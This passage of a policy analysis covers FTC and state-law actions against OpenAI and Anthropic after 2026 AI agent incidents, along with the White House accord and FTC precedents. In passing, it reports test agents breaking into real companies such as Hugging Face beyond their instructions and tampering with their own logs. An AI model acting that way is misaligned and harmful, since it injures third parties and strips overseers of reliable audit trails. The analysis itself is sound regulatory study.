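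The evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's public accounts are incomplete is much better than the evidence that they are selective. OpenAI misreported its agents' motive, and Anthropic missed its fourth case until it ran a larger search, but both look more like errors than concealment. Common Dreams relays an Axios report that the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, far more than either has described in public, though most of those may be trivial. The suspicion of selection rests mainly on redactions. Senator Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). A company could redact details for good security reasons or to protect itself, and readers can't tell which from the redacted text alone.

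The developers' best objection to an investigation is that they have disclosed a great deal they could have kept quiet. Two of the victims did not know that Claude had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them. If disclosure leads to a subpoena, the next company may not look very hard for such incidents, or may not tell anyone what it finds.

### Two developers, one report

Suppose that agents from developers A and B break into similar companies and do similar damage. Both developers find out, but A reports its incident and B says nothing. Suppose also that a full inquiry costs a company $100 million in legal bills and penalties, and that there is a 20% chance that a leak, an alert victim or a researcher like those at Transluce will expose B. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

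If the investigator gives no credit for self-reporting, A pays $100 million. B's expected cost is 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million, so A loses $80 million by being honest.

Now suppose the investigator cuts the cost by 75% for a company that reports itself. A pays $25 million, and B still expects to pay $20 million. Even this generous discount leaves silence slightly cheaper, because B will probably get away with it. In general, reporting pays only if

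cost after reporting < chance of exposure × cost after exposure.

If a company that hides an incident has a 20% chance of being exposed, the penalty discount for reporting must exceed 80% to make reporting worthwhile by itself. The investigator can also double the penalty for companies caught hiding an incident, or raise the chance of exposure by sending the same compulsory demand to every developer, including those that have reported nothing.

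| Policy of the inquiry | A reports | B stays silent (expected) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for reporting | $100m | $20m | Silence |
| 75% reduction for reporting | $25m | $20m | Silence |
| 75% reduction, and double cost for concealment | $25m | $40m | Reporting |
| 75% reduction, and demands to all developers that raise the chance of exposure to 60% | $25m | $60m | Reporting |

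The objection holds for an inquiry that pursues only the companies that confess, but not for inquiries in general. In this example, an investigator can fix the problem by combining leniency with compulsory demands, but not by offering leniency without any means of finding B's incident.

The example leaves out the goodwill A gains from customers and staff by reporting, and the possibility that B's own employees will reveal its incident. B may also not know about the incident because it never searched its logs. A rule that punishes only concealment would then reward B for not looking, so an investigator would have to treat poor monitoring as a fault too. Leniency also affects the victims of an incident. Hugging Face's losses are the same whether or not OpenAI discloses what happened, which is a reason to reduce the penalties for a company that reports but not the compensation it owes.

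The two companies known to have received the FTC's demands in October are the two that have disclosed the most, so a rival with an unreported incident currently has little reason to disclose it.

### Whether only compulsory process will do

The advocates who wrote to the Senate said voluntary transparency measures "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accuracy of the METR and Redwood review weakens their argument somewhat. OpenAI invited the reviewers in, and they promptly contradicted its account of why the agents had attacked. The reviewers also had technical skills that few government lawyers have.

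A harder objection is that agencies may obtain the documents and not understand them. METR and Redwood specialise in studying the behaviour of AI agents and used AI to help analyse the attack, but Casar noted that they still could not rule out errors in their analysis. An agency that usually handles deceptive advertising might do considerably worse.

Agencies can hire experts, though good ones are scarce and many work for the developers. The better reply is that many of the most important questions aren't technical, such as when the first alarm went off, who saw it, whether anyone proposed stopping the tests, and what their manager said. A competent lawyer with the emails and a sworn witness can answer these without understanding how developers train language models.

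The premise is too strong as worded, because a cooperative company can give a skilled reviewer better access than a subpoena would produce. But the company chooses the reviewer, the dates and the files, and it can withdraw its cooperation. METR and Redwood examined one week, and the warning signs that interest California's attorney general came before that week. Compulsory process is indispensable only when a company is unwilling to answer, but those are presumably the cases in which the answer matters most.

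### Whether the gain outweighs the cost

The most concrete risk of an investigation is to security. The records of a break-in may describe unpatched flaws, methods of attack and weaknesses in a developer's own defences. The FTC, a group of states, members of Congress and the European Commission are all asking about the same events, and each additional copy of the records gives a hostile government another chance to steal them. Investigators can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and they seldom need working attack code to establish who knew what. If a company and an investigator disagree over a redaction, a judge can review both versions.

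Political targeting is harder to guard against. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog post hostile to the big developers, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has publicly described the labs' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors. If that is right, the FTC is investigating companies whose public warnings its chairman distrusts, and nobody can be sure whether the evidence or the distrust came first. The variety of people asking questions is somewhat reassuring. Hawley is a Republican, Casar and Bonta are Democrats, and Iowa leads the group of 15 states. They are unlikely to share a partisan motive, though each may have their own. Sending every developer the same questions would help here too.

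A third objection is that delay favours China. Amodei wants to slow down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, and an investigation mostly takes up the time of lawyers and some engineers without stopping a training run. The objection is stronger against a court order that halts development, which a lawsuit might produce but a request for documents cannot.

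Some people who want tougher treatment of the developers doubt that investigations help. Mother Jones argued in September that the Senate inquiry looked like a "mild concession" to public anger rather than a path towards meaningful regulation. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Most AI bills had not reached a committee vote, and a hearing lets a senator appear tough on AI on television while continuing to block legislation.

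Supporters reply that an inquiry can supply facts for a law. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that senators were then debating a legal duty for developers to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm, with power for the commerce secretary to demand proof. By early December, Congress had passed no AI law. The pessimists have so far been right about the outcome, but it is hard to blame the inquiry, since Congress was not passing AI laws before it either.

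The benefits of a focused inquiry probably outweigh its drawbacks if it puts the same questions to all the developers and keeps dangerous details confidential. The case for a dozen overlapping inquiries that each demand everything from OpenAI is much weaker.

### The White House accord

The main alternative to compulsion is for the companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company should

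- monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, including whether they hack or access systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them as well;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a significant positive step. NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. A practical argument for the accord is that the companies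 could start at once, while a law would take months or years. The text also leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn the four steps into law.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, objects that nobody can enforce the accord. Its text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, points to the wording. The signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the negotiator says a government lawyer would strike out both words because no one can ever show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The negotiator also finds the accord less detailed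 than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports a complaint from Luiza Jarovsky, an expert on AI governance, that the accord leaves terms such as "robust internal controls" undefined.

In one sentence, the signers make a firmer commitment than these critics suggest: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can already act on such deception. The promise is vague, so a case would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible.

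A more basic problem with using the accord as a substitute for investigation is that the auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four steps requires anyone to explain what happened in July.

The administration doesn't seem to treat the accord as a replacement for investigation. News of the FTC's inquiry came one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

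### The developers' own calls for rules

The accord went less far than the proposals OpenAI and Anthropic had made that month. On 9 September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules that included testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Three days later Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who would check safety practices and report incidents. He took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and Altman agreed to do the same.

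On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, both companies went further. Amodei's second essay called for compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and that the government be able to block training or releases. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In *AI leaders beg*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took these proposals as a plain admission that the builders don't trust themselves to control what they are making.

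Others suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. His reasoning, in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of the same column, is about fixed costs. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. Anthropic had sold shares to the public two weeks before the essay, so its investors would presumably welcome anything that kept competitors out.

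Amodei's proposal differs somewhat from what one would expect of a company seeking protection from competition. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary, he would apply the law only to frontier companies, let states impose stricter rules and leave developers open to civil lawsuits. Most start-ups would therefore have no compliance costs. The law could still protect incumbents, however, because a start-up would face the full cost once it grew into a serious rival. But a rule that benefits incumbents can still be a good one. Established drug companies benefit from the expense of clinical trials, and few people would abolish the trials for that reason.

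A call for regulation is also weak evidence that a company will welcome an investigation. New rules apply to every company's future conduct, while investigators read one company's old emails. OpenAI published its appeal for mandatory rules on the date of Hawley's letter, nine days after giving House members only part of the incident logs they had requested. Its response to demands for its records is a better test of its sincerity than its essays. Another test will come when the embedded evaluators first find something their host company would prefer to keep private.

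## Consumer-protection inquiries by the US Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, because the agency has no law written for AI. Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices dates from 1938 and covers almost every kind of business. Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and a company can fail either one while passing the other.

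### Deception and unfairness

The FTC (1983) set out the deception test in a policy statement that it still uses. A practice is deceptive if

- the company says something, omits something or behaves in a way that is likely to mislead;
- it would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the claim or omission is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

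The FTC doesn't have to show that a claim actually deceived anyone. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. It generally ignores "puffing", obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously, and it doesn't hold companies liable for unreasonable misreadings, such as believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company aims a product at children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand the claim. OpenAI's assurances about its version of ChatGPT for teenagers would probably face a similar test.

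A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. Under a 1994 amendment to the Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm ordinarily doesn't qualify, so a case about lonely users growing attached to a chatbot would be harder to make than one about suicide. Speculative harm doesn't qualify either, but a small harm to many people can, and so can "a significant risk of concrete harm". When the FTC weighs the benefits, it also considers the burdens of its own remedy, such as weaker incentives to innovate.

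The test is strict because the agency once overreached. In the 1970s it used its unfairness power to enforce its own ideas of public policy, which alarmed Congress, and by the 1990s it had almost stopped using the power, according to a 2003 FTC speech. The resulting wording makes it hard to justify FTC action based on predictions of human extinction. A repeat of the Hugging Face break-in would much more plausibly count as a significant risk of concrete harm.

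### From demand to outcome

A consumer-protection case normally goes through these steps, most of which the FTC (2025) describes in a memo on its powers:

1. The staff open an investigation, ordinarily in secret.
2. The agency issues civil investigative demands. These can require written answers to questions as well as documents and testimony.
3. A company that objects can petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. If it still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and defying the court is contempt.
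4. If the staff find too little, they close the case, sometimes with a public closing letter. Such a letter typically cautions that closure does not mean the company obeyed the law.
5. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can issue a complaint. The company may then settle through a consent order without admitting liability. The public has 30 days to comment before the commissioners decide whether to make the order final.
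6. A company that prefers to fight goes before an administrative law judge at the agency, then the commissioners, then a federal appeals court. The FTC can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction.

A company that violates Section 5 for the first time usually pays no fine, because Section 5 itself carries none. The FTC can obtain fines from a company that breaks an existing order or knowingly breaks one of the agency's specific rules. One reason is to give companies fair warning, since "unfair" is a vague word and an order specifies exactly what the company must not do.

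The FTC also has difficulty getting compensation for consumers. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency cannot obtain it simply by suing for an injunction. The agency generally has to win its administrative case first, then show a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

Children's data is an important exception because a separate law and rule protect it. Microsoft paid $20 million in 2023 over children's data on its Xbox service, and the FTC didn't need an earlier order to get the money. OpenAI could also face a fine straight away if the FTC took up the states' claims that it collected children's data without proper consent. Meta and Google are more exposed than their rivals in one respect, since both are already under FTC privacy orders. A false privacy claim about a Meta chatbot could breach an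 existing order, while the same claim by a company without one would normally lead only to a new order.

### The 2023 demand and the 2025 study

The FTC's 20-page letter to OpenAI in 2023 covered data handling. According to Inc. Russia, citing The Wall Street Journal, the agency also asked how OpenAI assessed the risks of its models, including the risk of damaging people's reputations. This was a sensible question for a consumer agency because ChatGPT sometimes invented accusations against real people.

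The outcome of that inquiry is unclear. Inc. Russia and The Indian Express both mentioned the letter in 2026, but neither reported a complaint, a settlement or a closing letter. The FTC may have dropped the matter after its leadership changed in 2025, or folded it into the new inquiry. The lack of a reported outcome neither clears OpenAI nor suggests that the staff found a violation.

In September 2025 the FTC began a study of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It sent Section 6(b) orders to seven companies: Alphabet, which owns Google; Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI; Instagram; Meta; OpenAI; Snap; and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers, made money from users' attention, enforced age limits and handled what users typed.

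These questions bear on the dispute about causation. Only the companies know whether longer conversations made their safeguards less reliable, or whether a change that kept teenagers online also led to more crisis conversations. The FTC can order them to hand over the relevant records without anyone first having to prove that a chatbot caused a death. But the process is slow. The FTC took a year to report on AI partnerships, and an earlier study of social media and video streaming took nearly four.

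Answering a Section 6(b) order is also a lot of work. On 28 October 2026 the FTC sent new orders to nine companies for a study of personalised pricing. The National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) reports that the companies had 45 days to answer and that most questions covered the period since January 2023. The orders define a "document" to include employees' chats and material in ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, so a developer under investigation can expect the FTC to request its staff's conversations with its own chatbot.

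### The 2026 inquiry

The Indian Express reports that at least the early steps of the current inquiry came before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Inc. Russia, the FTC had another motive besides the break-ins. Over the summer, its officials noticed that the heads of AI companies were saying, in public and in private, that their technology could kill everyone. The agency wants to know whether the companies misled consumers about that danger.

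This would be an odd deception case. If the executives believe their warnings, the FTC would need to find product claims that hid or contradicted them, and a company can't easily hide a danger that its chief executive often describes in public. If they don't believe them, the FTC can act against opinions the speaker does not honestly hold, but it would also have to show that the warnings were likely to affect customers' purchases. Some people may well have chosen Claude because Anthropic seemed the most worried about AI, though proving this would take some effort.

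The FTC confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, and the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) noted that neither company immediately commented. On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and content about privacy policies. These materials would serve both tests, since marketing can show what a company promised, and incident records can show whether the promise was true and whether anyone was hurt.

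OpenAI said it would cooperate constructively and that safety remained a priority, Infobae reports. On 26 October an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. The spokesperson did not name the executives. The agency also did not confirm whether it had made the same demand of OpenAI's leaders, according to UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*. As of Infobae's report, the FTC had announced no date for the testimony and no formal action against either company.

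On the same day, Anthropic published its filing for a share sale, in which it told investors that it would probably remain under disproportionate government scrutiny and that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect a company from later shareholder lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. The offering could raise $100 billion or more, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*, so the legal costs would be small for Anthropic, and having to redesign Claude would matter much more.

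*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) names METR, an evaluator, alongside two developers in its headline. METR's legal position is different because it is a non-profit, and the FTC Act generally covers corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit. The agency can still demand evidence from METR, which has read transcripts that few other outsiders have seen, so METR makes more sense as a witness than as a target. However, a developer may be less willing to open its records to a reviewer if the FTC is likely to ask for them next.

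### Ferguson on who is liable

At a Reuters event on 25 September, FTC chairman Ferguson compared an AI agent to a tool and suggested that the developer who instructs it is liable for the harm it does. He dislikes talk of agents that "break loose". According to the Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he said that reviews of audit trails, the records of what a system did and was told to do, have shown agents carrying out the instructions they received.

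This is only partly right about Hugging Face. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but nobody told them to attack a real company. The agents also tampered with their own logs, which is a difficulty for a theory that relies on audit trails.

Ferguson's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with a tool, though. The unfairness test doesn't require intent, so a company can be responsible for a foreseeable injury it didn't intend. This is an advantage over hacking law. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, that the main federal hacking statute covers people who "intentionally access" a computer, which fits an agent's unplanned break-in poorly.

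Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer runs the agent. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summarises Ferguson as putting responsibility on an AI's human operators. In the July tests, the developer was also the operator. But if a small business asks Claude to collect some prices and Claude breaks into a competitor's database, the developer and the operator are different companies, and Ferguson's comparison doesn't make it obvious who is responsible.

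Ferguson's record suggests that he would hesitate to blame a developer for its customers' misuse of a tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC, with Ferguson as chairman, had cancelled the order by the end of 2025. His position would allow a case against OpenAI over tests it ran itself, but would make one over customers' misuse of ChatGPT harder to bring.

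Ferguson has also suggested that the FTC could use its power over companies that fail to disclose data breaches. That power would need some adapting, since it is usually used against companies that hide break-ins to their own systems. Here the developer's agent breaks into someone else's system, and the victim may not know.

### A safety policy that the company did not follow

Suppose a developer publishes a safety policy and then ignores part of it. Whether that is deceptive depends heavily on the wording, as these invented examples illustrate:

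| Published statement | Likely position if the company did not live up to it |
|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | Probably puffery, so no case |
| "We aim to isolate our tests from the internet" | A statement of intention, deceptive mainly if the company never meant it |
| "Our test systems have no internet access" | A factual claim, deceptive if it is false and material |
| "Outside experts review every model before release" | A factual claim about a practice, deceptive if the company skips reviews and the claim is material |

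Materiality is difficult to prove, though the FTC would start with an advantage because it presumes that express claims and safety claims are material. The developer could reply that nobody chooses a chatbot based on how its maker isolates hacking tests. That might be true of a student using ChatGPT for homework, but not of a bank deciding whether to give an agent access to its network. The FTC could more easily show that a promise about how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users is material, since parents plainly care about it.

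The best precedent is the FTC's 2002 case against Microsoft over Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one account. An add-on called Passport Wallet stored users' credit card details. After privacy groups complained, the FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated how well it protected this information. It also alleged that Microsoft had wrongly described purchases made with Wallet as safer than those made without it, and had collected a record of users' sign-ins that its privacy policy did not mention.

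The FTC had found no security breach, but its chairman at the time, Timothy Muris, said the agency would not wait for one before acting on false promises of security. Microsoft settled without admitting it had broken the law, and it paid no fine. A 20-year order required the company to stop misrepresenting its security, set up a thorough security programme and have an independent professional assess the programme every two years.

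The Passport case shows that the FTC can bring a deception claim over a false security promise even if nobody has been hurt, which makes such claims attractive for AI incidents with little visible damage. The comparison is imperfect, because Microsoft made its promises to Passport users about their own data, while a developer's promise to contain its agents mainly protects people who aren't its users.

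The order's practical effect is hard to judge. Microsoft had started a company-wide security drive months before the settlement, so later improvements were not all due to the FTC. In May 2003 a researcher showed that an attacker could reset the password of any Passport account. The press calculated a theoretical maximum fine of $2.2 trillion, based on up to $11,000 per violation of the order and about 200 million Passport accounts, but the FTC announced no fine.

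### A victim who was never a customer

The FTC would probably have to rely on unfairness rather than deception if it pursued OpenAI over the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Deception would be an awkward theory because Hugging Face's loss had nothing to do with being a customer, and OpenAI made no promise that Hugging Face relied on.

Section 5 requires an injury to "consumers" but doesn't require them to be the offender's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a case against Qchex, a website that let people create and send cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it to draw on other people's accounts. Many victims had never heard of Qchex, but the court still held the company responsible for causing them a substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid. The court covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic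 have their headquarters.

But the injury in Neovi was much clearer. Qchex users drew nearly 155,000 cheques, worth more than $400 million, on accounts that the company later froze for fraud. The Hugging Face break-in did little known damage, so the FTC would probably have to argue that it put many individual users at significant risk. The FTC would need evidence of whose data the agents could reach, so it has good reason to demand incident records before deciding whether to sue.

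The rest of the test favours the FTC. Hugging Face's users had no way to avoid an attack from a laboratory they weren't dealing with. OpenAI would point to the real benefits of testing whether a model can hack, but the FTC would say that the unfair practice was testing with poor isolation. OpenAI would then have to defend the benefits of the poor isolation, which are presumably just some saved time and money.

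Section 5 can also apply when the victims are foreign, because it covers practices that involve foreign commerce if important conduct takes place in the United States. The FTC could therefore examine the Australian Medicare incident if OpenAI made the relevant decisions in California, though it would still have to prove an injury.

If the FTC won a case against OpenAI, it would still have to decide what to order the company to do. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without clearly specifying what LabMD had to do. An order requiring OpenAI to keep its agents under adequate control could fail for the same reason. It would be easier to enforce an order that required OpenAI to cut off internet access during specified tests and to stop a test when a particular alarm sounded.

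### Facebook's two orders

Facebook's case shows what happens when a company breaks an FTC order. In 2011 the FTC alleged, among other things, that when Facebook users limited information to their friends, apps used by those friends could still collect it. The settlement became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy controls and required it to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. Like Microsoft, Facebook paid nothing and agreed to outside assessments every two years for 20 years. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented, partly because the settlement let Facebook expressly deny the allegations.

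The assessments missed the worst problem, which was that the developer of a personality-quiz app had passed Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015, but its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, still concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee revealed the scale of the affair in March 2018, and the FTC then opened an investigation.

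In July 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by, among other things, misleading users about what their friends' apps could collect. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, again without admitting the allegations. The company's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, so the fine came to

5 ÷ 55.8 = 9% of a year's revenue, or about 33 days of sales.

The alleged violations lasted longer than a year, so a fairer comparison uses more than one year's revenue. From 2013 to 2018 Facebook took in about $162 billion, and the fine was 3% of that. Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on the day the press reported the amount. Investors had expected a fine of roughly that size, so they may have been relieved that the settlement contained nothing worse.

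The FTC's three Republican commissioners approved the settlement and its two Democrats dissented. The majority said the fine was almost 20 times larger than any previous privacy or data-security penalty in the world, and doubted that a court would have awarded more. Of the dissenters, Rohit Chopra objected that the settlement left Facebook's advertising business intact and gave its executives broad immunity for past violations of the order, and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter would have sued Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives goes further than the FTC did with Zuckerberg, whom it did not question under oath before settling.

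Dissents like these help outsiders see what an agency considered and gave up. The commission approved the October 2026 pricing study by 2 votes to 0, and both commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, are Republicans. It might now settle with an AI developer without any published disagreement.

The 2019 settlement was also meant to fix the weak assessments. The new assessor had to gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on what Facebook's managers said. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally and could face penalties for a false statement.

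In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had broken its obligations again. It said the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and had let some apps keep receiving private data after promising to cut them off. The agency proposed banning Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta called this a "political stunt" and challenged the proceeding in court. The allegations don't prove that the $5 billion fine failed, particularly as some of the conduct began before the new order took effect. But the new assessor had reported gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme, which the old assessments had largely failed to do. The stricter rules for the assessor may therefore have been more effective at exposing problems than the fine was at preventing them.

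## Lawsuits by US states, and the Meta settlement as their model

State attorneys general can often seek a fine for a company's first offence, which the FTC usually can't. Every state has its own consumer-protection law, and most of these laws forbid roughly the same unfair and deceptive practices as Section 5 of the FTC Act. Many also let the attorney general ask a court to penalize a company for each violation and order it to change how it operates. By early December 2026, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, largely under such laws.

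An attorney general can demand documents before deciding whether to sue. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The states wanted records on advertising, health data, sycophancy, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, and how ChatGPT treats minors and older people.

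After the Hugging Face break-in, a smaller group of 15 states began with a letter to OpenAI. Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that the states were demanding an explanation and had told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the break-in until it could show that it had them under control. OpenAI had no legal duty to comply. On 21 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, as Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) explains. He is investigating whether OpenAI broke Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices.

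An attorney general also doesn't need an injured client. Because the test for deception is much like the FTC's, a state can largely avoid the dispute over whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. A state that also sues for negligence or a defective product still has to prove, for those claims, that the product did damage.

### How penalties add up

Florida law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. A violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida also claims that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13.

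Suppose that the number is 20,000, and that a court finds OpenAI unlawfully collected data from all of them and counts one violation per child. The maximum penalty is then

20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million.

The maximum penalty depends far more on what the court counts as one violation than on the $10,000 limit for each. If each child had 50 conversations and the court counted every conversation, the million violations would carry a maximum of $10 billion. If the court instead counted 20 misleading advertisements, the maximum would be $200,000.

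Courts rarely award the maximum in cases with this many violations. Judges commonly consider how much harm the company did, how deliberately it acted and what it can afford, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In 2020 a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had committed 275,195 violations in marketing pelvic mesh implants. He imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million. An appeals court reduced the total to $302 million by removing the penalties for sales representatives' conversations with doctors. The state hadn't shown what the representatives said. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for thousands of violations involving child safety, less than a fifth of what the state had sought.

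Legislators can also cap the total penalty. Under Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, which takes effect in July 2027, a chatbot operator will owe $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000, unless the actual damages are higher. That maximum would be negligible for OpenAI. Idaho's current suit relies on its general consumer law, which gives the state more room to seek a penalty large enough to matter to the company.

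### Florida

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier's complaint of 1 June 2026 contains ten counts, four of them under the state's consumer law. The others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. He is also trying to hold Altman personally liable, alleging that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review.

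The claims about safety promises vary in strength. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", a specific assurance that parents might well rely on. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates "in your pocket" is closer to puffery. Florida points out that some advertisements showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm but did not mention that it makes mistakes.

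Florida argues that ChatGPT's use of "I" and emotional language falsely represents it as having human characteristics. This argument seems weak for adults, since few of them think they are talking to a person. It is stronger for young children and for users whose delusions already involve the chatbot.

The children's data claim will probably depend on what OpenAI knew. The federal children's privacy law covers a general-purpose service only when the operator actually knows it is collecting data from a child under 13. Florida says that OpenAI knows children use ChatGPT, that they can enter a false birth date, and that data collection begins before a user creates an account. OpenAI could reply that knowing some users are children is different from knowing which ones.

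Florida uses the federal law as a standard for what is unfair, but its lawyers expressly disclaimed every federal claim. That made it easier to argue that the case belonged in state court. A federal judge sent it back there in September.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the order would require OpenAI to stop developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Someone seeking such an order normally has to show that waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Florida argues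 a state enforcing its own law doesn't have to prove this separately.

Uthmeier also argues that OpenAI has in effect asked for the order, because Altman has called for governments to restrain AI development. But Altman asked for rules that would apply to every developer, and an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. The pause is some evidence that the company could comply, but it also makes an emergency order less urgent.

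The request about new models is the hardest to justify, because it would have a Florida circuit court supervise research in San Francisco under a law meant to protect Florida consumers. The restrictions on minors are much closer to that law's purpose. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported in late September that the judge had not yet ruled.

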